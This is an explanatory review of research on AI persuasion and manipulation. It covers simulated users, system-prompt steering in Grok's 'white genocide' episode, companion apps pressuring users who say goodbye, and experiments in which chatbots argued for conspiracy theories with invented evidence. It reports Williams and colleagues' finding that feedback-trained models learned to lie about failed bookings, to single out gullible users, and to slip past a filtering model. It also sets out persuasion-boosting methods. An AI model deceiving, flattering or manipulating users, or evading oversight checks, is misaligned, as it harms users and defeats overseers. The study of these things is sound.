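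Simulated users can be easy to persuade for the wrong reasons. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested a persuader that simply repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". Language models playing users changed their views more after this repetition than after arguments from OpenAI's GPT-5. In one case, GPT-5 barely changed a simulated user's view of internet censorship, while repetition moved it from 3% agreement to 92%. The repeating persuader ranked ahead of five leading models with one kind of simulated user, but last with a simulator that explicitly tracked related beliefs. The comparison did not include people, but they probably wouldn't find repetition more convincing than argument. A system trained on the first kind of simulator could learn to repeat claims instead of arguing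 for them.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same tasks and found that more capable models were not reliably more realistic as simulated users. The simulated users also gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) likewise found a large gap between the behavior of real users and that of 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks.

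Simulation also gives a planner information that it won't have with a person. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) get around the problem of late rewards by checking the simulated target after every turn. They ask the model playing the target three questions and read the answers from its internal probabilities. They use these answers to score each of the persuader's moves during training, but nobody can read a human user's answers this way.

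### Is a chatbot a feedback controller?

Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, argues that conversation gives an AI system the feedback it needs to influence a user. *The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) describes a loop in which the system tries to influence the user, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats. Rosenberg calls the resulting risk the "AI manipulation problem".

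Rosenberg models such a conversation as feedback control, the branch of engineering behind thermostats. A homeowner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the room, and a controller turns the heat up or down to reach that temperature. In a conversation, the sponsor's objective replaces the temperature setting, the user replaces the house, and the chatbot acts as both thermometer and controller. He compares social media campaigns to buckshot and conversational agents to heat-seeking missiles, which correct their course until they hit the target.

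Rosenberg expects these systems to read a user's tone of voice, facial expressions and pupil size, and to record which arguments work on each person. He repeated this prediction in a 2024 VentureBeat article, after OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot that responded to tone of voice and facial cues. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) applies it to smart glasses. In one scenario, the glasses show a realistic virtual couple talking in a café, and their conversation gradually shifts toward a sponsor's objective.

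Any chatbot with an objective in its system prompt can read a reply, change its approach and try again. Rosenberg makes the stronger claim that this loop will make chatbots highly skilled at reaching their objective. Whether it does depends on how well they can read people and whether they can work out what to do next.

The readings are noisy. In the first wildfire simulation, an AI judge read full transcripts to decide whether each resident had agreed to leave. It matched human judges only 72% of the time, although a revised judge reached about 90%. Agreement to leave is also easier to detect than a private change of mind. Moore and colleagues measured people's beliefs during a conversation by asking them to rate their agreement after every message. A system that hides its objective can't do that, because the questions would reveal the objective.

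Models have also had trouble finding out what people think. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) used a game in which a player persuades someone by choosing which facts to reveal. o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, did far better than people when players already knew what the other side knew and wanted, but worse when they had to find this out by asking. Newer models, which these experiments didn't test, may be better at asking.

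Even if a chatbot could read a user's state of mind perfectly, it would still have to choose a response. A thermostat always adds heat when a room is too cold, but a chatbot might offer a doubtful user evidence, ask a question, tell a story or drop the subject, and any of these could make things worse. In the wildfire study, AI operators persuaded 77–84% of human participants who behaved as expected, but only 47–60% of those who made new demands or departed from the script. Human operators in an earlier version of the study did better overall, mainly with residents who needed practical help. The AI operators often said plausible things to such residents without arranging transport for them.

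People also don't respond to persuasion the way a house responds to heating. Moore and colleagues followed 84 people through conversations with GPT-5 and found that about half barely changed their minds. The others changed their views a lot early on, then moved partway back. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (2022) notes that classical control theory assumes the controller's actions don't change the mathematical description of the controlled system. A user who notices a sales pitch may stop trusting the chatbot, so a tactic that worked earlier may fail later.

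The user can change the controller too. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modelled conversations in which people and chatbots endorsed delusions, and found influence in both directions. The chatbot's influence on the person remained detectable for nine messages, and the person's influence on the chatbot for four. That difference gives Rosenberg some support, but the thermostat comparison doesn't account for the user changing the views the chatbot expresses.

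A system can plan without using feedback. In the invented two-turn example, the best plan is to ask about concerns and then make the request, whatever the user says in between, so a fixed script would do just as well.

Feedback becomes useful with a third turn. Assume that open users leave if they refuse a request, and that 10% of them leave if the system asks about their concerns again. The best fixed script asks about concerns and then makes two requests, succeeding with probability 0.39. A system that could tell who had become open would make its request to those users and ask the doubtful ones about their concerns again. It would succeed with probability 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.36 = 0.41. In this example, even knowing exactly who had become open adds less than two percentage points, though the gain could be much larger with other numbers.

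Experiments with people also suggest that models can persuade without reading their targets well. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 failed a controlled test of reasoning about what the other side knew and wanted, yet was highly effective at persuading human targets. It asked them fewer questions about what they knew and wanted than human persuaders did, and gave them more information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) similarly found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them give more information, while tailoring arguments to the individual had a comparatively small effect.

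Rosenberg proposes that regulators ban platforms from "closing the loop" around users for persuasion, for example by barring them from tracking emotional reactions in real time. That would restrict one kind of feedback, but companies can also learn from results across many conversations. When Fliggy's negotiator made systematic mistakes, such as discussing only one of several prices in a call, the team changed the judge's instructions or added a rule and trained the model further, none of which required tracking customers' emotions. An operator that counts sales over thousands of conversations can average out much of the noise that makes one person's reactions hard to interpret, and keep whatever works.

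## Who or what chooses the outcome?

The user, the operator, or the developer that trained the model can choose the outcome a system steers toward. An outcome can also arise without anyone choosing it, when training rewards users' approval or the time they spend and the system learns a tactic that raises the score. The source determines where someone would have to look to find the objective.

| Source | How the objective enters | Who could notice |
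|---|---|---|
| User | A request in the conversation, or a saved preference | The user |
| Operator | The system prompt | Anyone who can read the prompt, or who sees enough odd replies |
| Developer | Training examples and rewards | The developer's staff, or outsiders who test the model |
| No one | A reward that an unplanned tactic happens to raise | Possibly nobody, unless someone looks for the tactic |

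The simplest case is when the user chooses the outcome. Someone who asks a chatbot to hold them to a running plan has set the objective and will recognise when the chatbot nags them about it. This becomes steering only if the chatbot keeps pushing after the user has dropped the plan.

### The operator: Grok and "white genocide"

The best-known case of steering through a system prompt involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that courts and journalists have widely disputed.

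In *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot brought up ‘white genocide’ in unrelated queries*, Gold describes a user who asked Grok to discuss another user in the style of a pirate. The reply opened with "Argh, matey", then moved to farm attacks in South Africa, still in pirate style. Grok gave similar replies to people who had asked about a baseball player's earnings or a video of a fish going down a toilet. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports another, to a question about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service.

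xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that replies to people on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor replies around the clock. As VentureBeat pointed out, the company did not name the person responsible or reveal exactly what the change said.

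People noticed because the replies were public and badly out of place. X users posted examples, and CNBC reproduced the behavior. If the replies had appeared in private chats, each person would have seen one strange answer and had little reason to suspect that the chatbot had been instructed to give it. Velez and colleagues describe the episode as unusually blatant and note that a chatbot risks detection when it raises a topic unprompted.

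Grok's own answers did not clarify what had happened. It told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, according to SpaceDaily. It told another that it had not been instructed to accept the claim as fact, and it told CNN that it had failed to move on from an incorrect topic.

X users discovered an earlier change to Grok in February 2025 by reading its prompt, which was open to them. The change was an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI reversed it after people pointed it out, and that cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who hadn't asked for confirmation.

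Publishing prompts helps only if the published version is complete. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic material, and xAI again blamed Grok's instructions. One instruction, quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, was to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found that another instruction xAI had blamed did not appear in the history of its published prompts.

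The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that only two of eight developers, Anthropic and xAI, shared the system prompts of their leading systems. Anthropic's covered its own website and mobile apps but not the products that other companies build on its models, so someone using a bank's chatbot could not learn the bank's instructions from them.

### The developer: objectives set in training

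A developer can also build an objective into the model by choosing which examples to train it on and which replies to reward. There is then no written instruction that an employee could leak or a user could read. An operator who builds a product on the model may not know about the objective either.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such training changes a model's persuasiveness. The researchers had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny, and measured their positions before and after. A small open model refused to write more persuasively, even in a version modified to refuse less. Training it on conspiracy websites removed the refusals. Further training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained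 version. A last stage, which taught the model to prefer the more effective of two arguments, added only 0.03.

That result is weak evidence. The study tested a single small model and used one-off texts instead of conversations. Texts by GPT-4, a much stronger model, shifted readers' views no more than neutral text did, which suggests the test was a poor measure of what a capable model can do. The loss of refusals still shows that a developer can train away a model's reluctance to carry out an objective.

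Training can also make a model favor its developer's views, even when nobody is known to have ordered it. xAI said in July 2025 that when people asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model reasoned that it had none but that xAI had built it. It then searched for what the company or Musk had said, in order to match its answer to theirs. Willison reported that xAI's fix included adding an instruction to the prompt for Grok to base its responses on independent analysis.

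### No one: rewards that depend on the user

When a developer trains a chatbot on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or another ten minutes of conversation, those reactions depend on the user as well as the reply. The system can therefore raise its score by giving better replies or by making the user easier to please, and the score doesn't show which one happened.

Take a chatbot that discusses the news, with invented numbers. The user approves of 60% of balanced conversations. If the chatbot instead spends two conversations making the user angrier at one political party, the user approves of only 40% of those, but then approves of 80% of one-sided conversations. Over ten conversations, the expected number of approvals is:

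- Stay balanced: 10 × 0.6 = 6.0
- Change the user first: 2 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.2

Training that counts all ten reactions would favour the second approach, even though nobody at the company asked for angrier users. If training counted only the next reaction, it would not favour that approach, since 0.4 is less than 0.6, but it could still teach the chatbot to exploit weaknesses the user already has.

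Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They had Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, talk to simulated users. They then retrained it on the conversations those users rated especially well or badly, and repeated the process.

| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
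|---|---|---|
| User wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the wish | To encourage it |
| User wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| User is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good mood later in the conversation, after trying it | To leave out the dangers, so that more users tried it |
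| User asks a political question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. Only the third situation closely matches the news example, because there the model gains by changing what the user does. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic. In the other three situations, the model mostly tells users what they want to hear or hides things from them.

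More worryingly, when Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users in the first situation reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions. It gave them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. Some descriptions practically labelled the user as gullible, but the researchers report that the result did not depend on that cue.

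A developer watching average results could easily miss this. User satisfaction was rising, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change. The model's written reasoning didn't help much either, because it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The attempted fixes worked only in part. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the first model from lying, but it learned to discourage the user from booking instead, which the second model was less likely to catch. For example, the first model asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

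The researchers designed the simulated users in these experiments to give exploitable feedback, so the results show that such feedback can teach manipulation, but not that commercial training has done so. Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding the model over conversations of up to ten steps, where the invented example suggests that changing the user should earn the most reward. Training became unstable, and harmful behavior did not increase significantly compared with the shorter versions. They attribute this to their training method, so long-term manipulation of this kind remains a prediction.

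Studies of people support the premise that users reward the wrong things. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others from the same period, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions. In later experiments described by The Transmitter, people trusted flattering responses more and were more likely to return to the model that gave them. They often called such models "objective" or "fair" even when the models just echoed their views. A developer that trained a model on approval or return visits would therefore reward flattery without intending to.

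### Companion apps and the goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, and most earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave.

The researchers first checked how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. In three collections of conversations, users did so 12% to 23% of the time, and more often in long conversations. They then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the companion, and then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list. They repeated this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

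PolyBuzz responded with emotional pressure 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellbeing app, never did. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average of the other five apps. Including Flourish lowers the average to 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had created and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave either a polite farewell or one of five replies taken from the apps, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read almost the same replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

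| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hinting at "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaining that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Saying the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
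| Pleading that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer. The paper's headline figure is an increase of "up to 14×", which roughly fits the number of messages, but time rose by a factor of six at most. Part of the increase is ordinary conversation, since people are more likely to ask a question after a promise of one more thing than after a polite farewell. In a follow-up experiment, people who received the "one more thing" reply enjoyed the prospect of continuing no more than those who received a polite goodbye. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the user had repeated that they were leaving.

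The most effective tactic, the "one more thing" reply, also carried the least risk for the company. People who read it were no more inclined to quit the app or complain about it than people who read the neutral farewell. A company that kept whatever lengthened sessions and watched for complaints would probably keep that reply.

None of this shows who chose the objective. De Freitas and colleagues point to the apps' commercial incentives, and Flourish, the only app that sold no premium extras, fits that explanation. But one app is weak evidence, and the replies alone don't show whether they came from an instruction, training on engagement, or a character's fictional role. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character written as a jealous lover might beg the user to stay regardless of what the company wanted.

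### Writing assistants with a built-in opinion

A model may also favor some opinions because of the text it learned from, even if no one intended it to. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) examines how such a bias affects people who write with the model's help. It compares this bias to a default option. If an assistant makes one view easier to express, more people may express it and then come to hold it, an effect the paper calls "latent persuasion".

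In one experiment, 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. A hidden prompt told the model to explain why social media is good for half of those with an assistant, and why it is bad for the other half. The model tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers also inserted a reminder just before the writer's latest sentence each time. The slant of the suggestions affected both what people wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

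*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) followed this up with two experiments and 2,582 participants. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, about which people may have firmer views than they do about social media. Attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position. Most participants did not notice the influence and described the suggestions as reasonable and balanced. Telling them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

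*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that people writing with suggestions start by evaluating what the assistant offers instead of composing first. Writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the final text, even though the suggestions had set the starting point.

The lean was deliberate in both opinion experiments. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong lean to find out what was possible, so their result doesn't show how much an ordinary assistant changes its users' opinions. An accidental lean would probably be weaker and might vary from topic to topic. It would also be harder to find, since neither the operator nor the developer would know to look for it.

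### Persuasion in ordinary answers

Chatbots also use persuasive techniques when nobody has given them a position to argue. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined this in 6,000 simulated conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each conversation began with a question adapted from one of 40 popular Reddit posts on marketing, politics, mental health or general explanations. A model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional. The researchers told the chatbot to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it minimal instructions in the others. Another model labelled the techniques in each reply.

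Chatbots given minimal instructions used at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts. But the most common technique, found in 69% of the chatbots' replies, was "logical appeal", which would include explaining why a budget needs a buffer. By that definition almost any helpful answer counts as persuasive, so the near-100% figure is weak evidence of steering. Poungpeth and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, and they acknowledge that a message can use a technique without being persuasive.

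Alibaba's Qwen3 appealed to positive emotions 11 percentage points more often than the average for all five models, and Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeals 9 points more often than average. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that developers' training choices shape these differences, so someone who seeks support for depression may receive much more validation from one product than from another.

Logical appeals also became more common when the AI was instructed to persuade, and the use of framing, which presents facts in a particular light, rose by 18 points. The share of replies that encouraged reflection on the question fell from about a fifth to under 4%.

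## How persuasive are language models in a conversation devoted to persuasion?

In a text conversation devoted to persuasion, recent leading models shift people's stated opinions on policy by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for champion debaters. The models shift support for a presidential candidate much less, and most of the change in policy opinions disappears within months.

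### AI against expert persuaders

In the hardest test so far, Hackenburg and colleagues ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, each participant discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with a stranger, without knowing whether the stranger was human or AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

The researchers wanted strong human competitors for the AI. They held a three-week tournament for 1,154 crowdworkers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete with it. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which positions everyone would argue, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. A third group consisted of 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000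 persuasive conversations in their careers. The best persuader among the tournament winners, the debaters and the canvassers won £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Each row adds up to about 12.9 because the researchers compared every group with the same AI average, taken over three experiments. The debaters trailed the AI in their own experiment by 6.0 points.

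No individual human did better than the AI either. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, and the largest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. After about eight hours of this, they wrote longer messages with more facts. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

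The rules suited the AI in some ways. The platform disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply, so they had to compose each message from scratch. They were also typing to strangers, so they couldn't use their face and voice as a canvasser on a doorstep can, or rely on existing trust as a doctor messaging a patient can.

There is less evidence about voice. *The Sound of Persuasion* reports an experiment in which 4,300 people had phone conversations with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. The agents used the same prompt but had either a male-sounding or a female-sounding voice, chosen at random. Neither voice was more persuasive overall, but female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. A voice can therefore weaken an argument in ways that a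 text experiment would miss. The experiment did not compare AI callers with human callers, so it doesn't show which are more persuasive.

### Why an earlier review found a tie

In 2025, the evidence suggested that language models and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared the two directly. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

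That average mostly describes an earlier generation of systems. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude Sonnet 3.7. Four of the seven studies tested one-off messages, and three of those four used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Results also varied widely between studies, and chance accounted for only about a quarter of the variation, so some models may have lost badly and others won even though the average was a tie.

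One reason for the change may be the move from messages to conversations, although studies disagree about how much that matters. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive persuasion was not clearly better than a single generic message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a much larger study, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and the advantage for GPT-4.5 was 52%. Those advantages are about three points of opinion, a difference that could easily go undetected in a smaller study.

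### What makes one model more persuasive than another

The levers study, published in *Science* in December 2025, is the best source on how an operator or developer could make a model more persuasive. It covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different later training by OpenAI, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness.

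Training aimed at persuasion also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained a scoring model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change the other person's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This increased the effect of two open Llama models by an average of 2.3 points. The smaller one, which can run on a good laptop, went from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without access to a leading company's model and without having to get past its safeguards. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations, by contrast, made no detectable difference.

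Instructions mattered about as much. The best of the eight tested was to supply facts and evidence, which produced an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experiences, both did worse than the plain instruction, despite their good reputation among campaigners. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than a point.

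### Speed, length and the number of claims

The instruction to use facts worked, which suggested that models persuade by providing a large quantity of information. Researchers measure this quantity as claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. In the levers study, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the idea by limiting one group's AI to messages about as long as the debaters' and making it take about as long to reply.

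| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | about 37 | – |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | about 12 | −4.2 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | about 4.6 | −4.1 |
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | about 3 | −6.0 |

The debaters' claim counts are approximate. They follow from the reported increase after coaching, which was about 1.6 claims or 54%.

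At human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. Persuasion also rose with claim density across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. A line drawn through the groups' averages accounted for 89% of the differences in their effects (R² = 0.89). The line used a logarithmic scale for claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 counts for as much as going from 20 to 40. Once the researchers took the number of claims into account, it made no detectable difference whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

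This is good evidence that the AI's advantage comes from how much it can say. People were randomly assigned to the slowed AI, so the restrictions must have caused the loss of 4.2 points. People's ratings also fit this explanation. Those who talked to the slowed AI rated its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower than those who talked to the unrestricted version. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood were only 6 or 7 points lower, and they found the AI more humanlike.

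But the experiment doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the restrictions changed the waiting time, the length of the messages and the number of claims all at once. A longer message can also explain an idea better or make the writer look more expert. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long messages arriving instantly give people less opportunity to think of counterarguments than short, slow ones do. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the three factors independently, for example by having the AI send long messages that contain few claims.

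The R² is also less decisive than it looks because persuaders were not randomly assigned a number of claims, and those who make many probably differ in other ways from those who make few. The figure also comes from 13 averages, which hide most of the variation between people, so the number of claims someone had read would predict their change of opinion much less well.

The debaters' results are also hard to explain by the number of claims alone. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the debaters did after coaching, yet the difference in persuasion was 0.0 points, with a margin of error from −1.7 to 1.6. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims, or did something else well that the AI did not. Nor does each claim seem to add a fixed amount. The slowed AI made 25 fewer claims than the unrestricted one, so at 0.30 points per claim it should have lost 7.5 points, but it lost only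 4.2. Diminishing returns would explain the smaller loss, and the logarithmic scale allows for them.

Telling a model to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested the most effective instruction from the levers study and found no overall benefit in their first experiment. With GPT-4.1, the instruction reduced the number of people persuaded from about 17 in 100 to about 13. This would be evidence against claim density itself only if GPT-4.1 had actually made more claims when given the instruction. But it does show that the same instruction can work with one model and fail with another.

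If persuasion depends on the quantity of information, a chatbot limited to a sentence or two per conversation, like the one in the eight-week field experiment, loses most of its advantage.

### Do the claims have to be true?

Claims apparently don't have to be accurate to persuade. In the expert study, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did (an R² of 0.75). People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up.

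Fact-checks in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* rated 81% of the models' claims as more accurate than not, but the settings that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

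The false claims were probably a side effect of this approach, though, not the reason it worked. When the researchers told one large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. Fact-checks in the first three experiments rated 91% of the theories false. One participant started out 49% confident that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. GPT-4o agreed and supplied invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation in which the AI corrected its false claims.

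On average the changes were smaller, but the AI promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them:

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
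| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The instructions allowed the models to lie, except in the row where GPT-4o had to be accurate. OpenAI's safeguards on ordinary GPT-4o made almost no difference, since it complied with the request to promote a conspiracy theory 97% of the time. Among the newer models, only GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

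Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, but reduced its power to debunk them by little or nothing. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't try to promote the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. The rest came from conversations in which it did argue for the theory, but with only 64% of its usual effect.

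That remaining 64% is a reason to doubt that fact-checking will solve the problem. Only 6% of the model's claims were now plainly false, down from 23%, so it misled people mostly by choosing suggestive but true facts and leaving out the context. David Rand, an author of both the conspiracy study and the levers study, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission." Claude Opus 4.6 produced the biggest increase in belief in the table, even though only about 41% of its claims for conspiracy theories were false, compared with 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro.

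The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Corrections in the same experiment also worked well, leaving people about 6 points less convinced than they had been at the start. But those people were told immediately that the AI had misled them, and then got a tailored rebuttal. Users of a commercial chatbot with a hidden objective would be unlikely to get either.

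Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the chat. After debunking, the share who would publicly post in favor of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After promotion, it rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and even the largest rise might have been chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, although nobody published these posts.

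All the participants had picked a theory they were undecided about, so they were probably easier to persuade than firm believers or sceptics. The experiments also had no control group that heard no argument. For that comparison, Costello and colleagues rely on earlier studies in which people who discussed an unrelated topic hardly changed their minds.

### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether a short conversation could get people to do something that takes more effort than changing an answer on a survey. They had 14,779 British adults talk to an AI, then invited them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive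 updates from the organisation behind the petition.

The persuasive conversation increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral chat. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the most effective instructions for changing opinions but the least effective of eight for getting signatures, though it still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised the rate by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the approaches raised it by 23.7. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. An operator who wants action may therefore get more of it by nudging sympathisers than by winning over opponents, and a survey of opinions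 would miss much of the effect.

In these petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how much an approach changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. I would not make much of this, because a real relationship would have been hard to detect. The first experiment had only 15 combinations of model and instruction. The second had only eight approaches, and all eight increased signing by similar amounts.

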